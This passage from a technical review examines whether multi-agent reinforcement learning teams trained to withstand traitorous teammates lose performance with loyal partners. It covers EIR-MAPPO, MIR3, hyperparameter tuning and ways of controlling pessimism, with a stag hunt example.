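*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a much larger loss. Retraining cut a StarCraft team's win rate when the attacker was absent from 95 to 35 per cent. Only some adversarial training schemes, therefore, keep the loss small.

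### Other claims of robustness without loss

Li, Guo and colleagues report that EIR-MAPPO cooperates with loyal teammates about as well as plain MAPPO in all three tasks they tested. The matrix game is the most informative, because an agent that always played safe would lose half its reward with a loyal partner. EIR-MAPPO's belief network appears to let the agent avoid that loss, but traitors are unusually easy to detect in this game. Kazari and Dán found that EIR-MAPPO reduced performance with loyal teammates in a different foraging task.

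*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* claims that MIR3 does not harm cooperation and, with a weak penalty, improves it slightly. However, its StarCraft teams received extra units to make up for a traitor. These units also make the battle easier when everyone is loyal, which could hide any harm to cooperation.

Qu and colleagues trained teams to handle changes in the environment, not adversarial teammates. They found that training for the worst environment did not necessarily lower rewards in the original one, and in several cases raised them. They suggest that the training offsets errors caused by agents seeing only part of the state and acting separately. When they changed only the season in their building task, the version with a distance limit raised QMIX's normalised reward from 0.895 to 0.916 and VDN's from 0.877 to 0.898. Both gains exceed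 the reported standard errors of 0.006 to 0.012.

### What tuning alone can do

In 82,620 tests, Li, Mao and colleagues showed that policies that cooperate well also tend to be robust, as long as disturbances are mild. For each kind of disturbance, they correlated policies' rewards with and without it. The more damage a disturbance did, the weaker this correlation was, in a nearly linear relationship with a coefficient of 0.85.

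The link under mild disturbances needs no special explanation. If a disturbance takes 10 per cent of every policy's reward, rewards with and without it are perfectly correlated, even though no policy is more robust than another. The link also provides little evidence about how much reward a defence sacrifices when every teammate is loyal, because nearly all the policies in the study trained without one. But it does suggest that a designer who expects only small faults can start by making the team better at its ordinary task.

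Li, Mao and colleagues then chose the training settings that gave the best combination of cooperation, robustness and recovery on each task. Compared with default settings, these raised cooperation by an average of 52.60 per cent, robustness by 34.78 per cent and recovery by 60.34 per cent. In teams trained with ERNIE, the same settings improved the three measures by 89.43, 65.83 and 82.96 per cent, respectively.

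Three changes helped consistently:

- They saved the version of the team with the best combined score instead of the last one.
- The critic learned faster than the policies, so its estimates kept up with them.
- The networks used Leaky ReLU units, which pass on a small fraction of negative inputs instead of setting them to zero.

Some standard practices often did harm. One was sharing one network among all agents, which can stop them from learning different roles and gives them all the same weaknesses. Another was generalised advantage estimation, which judges actions partly by the critic's predictions. Li, Mao and colleagues suspect that errors in those predictions build up when rewards are sparse and variable.

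The percentages probably overstate what a new user would gain. Choosing the best of many settings by their test scores favours lucky results, and the defaults were the same for every task. Still, settings had a stronger effect than the choice of algorithm in 9 of the 18 tasks. A researcher who tunes a new defence but leaves the baseline at its defaults could easily hide a loss of several points when every teammate is loyal. The WALL paper searched for the best attack settings for its own method but used the published settings for rival methods.

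### Controlling pessimism

Designers can limit how pessimistic a team becomes in several ways.

| Control | What it limits | Risk if badly set |
|---|---|---|
| Attack budget | The harm an attacker can do in one episode | Too large, and the team's choices no longer affect the result |
| Prior | How often a traitor appears in training | Too high, and agents distrust loyal partners |
| Curriculum | When attacks begin and how quickly they grow | Too fast, and the team never learns to cooperate |
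| Penalty strength | How much training restricts policies or discounts the future | Too strong, and agents ignore useful information or later rewards |
| Belief | How long an agent stays cautious with a particular partner | Inaccurate, and agents abandon loyal partners or trust traitors |

The stag hunt shows why the budget and the curriculum need to match. Suppose a learning partner hunts the stag 90 per cent of the time, and an attacker replaces its choice with the hare in a quarter of the rounds. The learner then sees the partner hunt the stag in 67.5 per cent of rounds, which is below the 70 per cent threshold, and starts to prefer the hare. Ganguly and colleagues show that ordinary learning doesn't recover from this collapse, because below the threshold every update makes cooperation less likely. If the partner has already learned to hunt the stag every time, the same attacks leave the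 rate at 75 per cent and cooperation survives. Training without attacks first, as WALL does, could therefore help a joint plan survive attacks that would have destroyed it earlier in training.

As a remedy, Ganguly and colleagues shrink the updates for hunting the stag while the partner is unpredictable. Their experiments offer little support for this, because the paper describes the same setting as risk-averse in one place and risk-seeking in another.

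Settings that control robustness can have a narrow useful range. MIR3's developers tried penalties up to 200 times as strong as the largest one that worked, and Qu and colleagues' uncertainty set helped in StarCraft only when it was small. In both cases, the right setting depends on the task, and finding it takes extra training runs.

An agent's belief about its partner is the only one of these controls that adjusts to that partner during an episode, and it can also correct a prior that is too high. The agent in the earlier example earns 10 by relying on a loyal teammate and 4 by acting alone, and should rely on a teammate only if the chance of betrayal is below 0.3. If half of its training partners were traitors, it starts by acting alone. One act of help lowers its estimate of that chance from 0.5 to 0.25, and from then on it cooperates. Without a belief or memory, it would keep acting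 alone and forgo 6 points each time it met a loyal partner.

The high prior still makes the agent slower to rely on a loyal teammate again after that teammate fails to help once. The agent needs to see three acts of help first, whereas one would be enough with the correct prior of 0.1.

### Tasks that need trust

*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) shows that caution can harm cautious partners. Its policies trained in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with nine partners, ranging from one that always cooperated to one that always defected. The policy trained to maximise its worst-case payoff did worse with a copy of itself than with any other test partner, however unfamiliar. Another policy minimised its largest regret, an objective that puts less weight on hopeless partners because no choice would have done much better with them.

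Most tests of robust teams avoid tasks that need every member, since a traitor would make them impossible. In Li, Guo and colleagues' foraging task, the loyal agents can still collect all the food with a traitor among them, and in their StarCraft battle, three loyal marines can still beat three enemies. Because members can partly replace one another in these tasks, robust training should only slightly reduce performance when every teammate is loyal. The result was less favourable in the eight-agent factory, where agents need to pass close to one another, because teams trained mostly among antagonists had learned to avoid everyone.

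Level-Based Foraging would allow a direct test of how this loss of performance depends on trust. A designer could set the food levels so that two, three or all four agents must load each item, then compare defended and undefended teams with no traitor present. If all four are needed, no defence can help against a traitor, so the gain under attack, $g$, is zero. Any performance the defence loses without a traitor then puts the break-even share at 1, and the defence could never produce a net gain.
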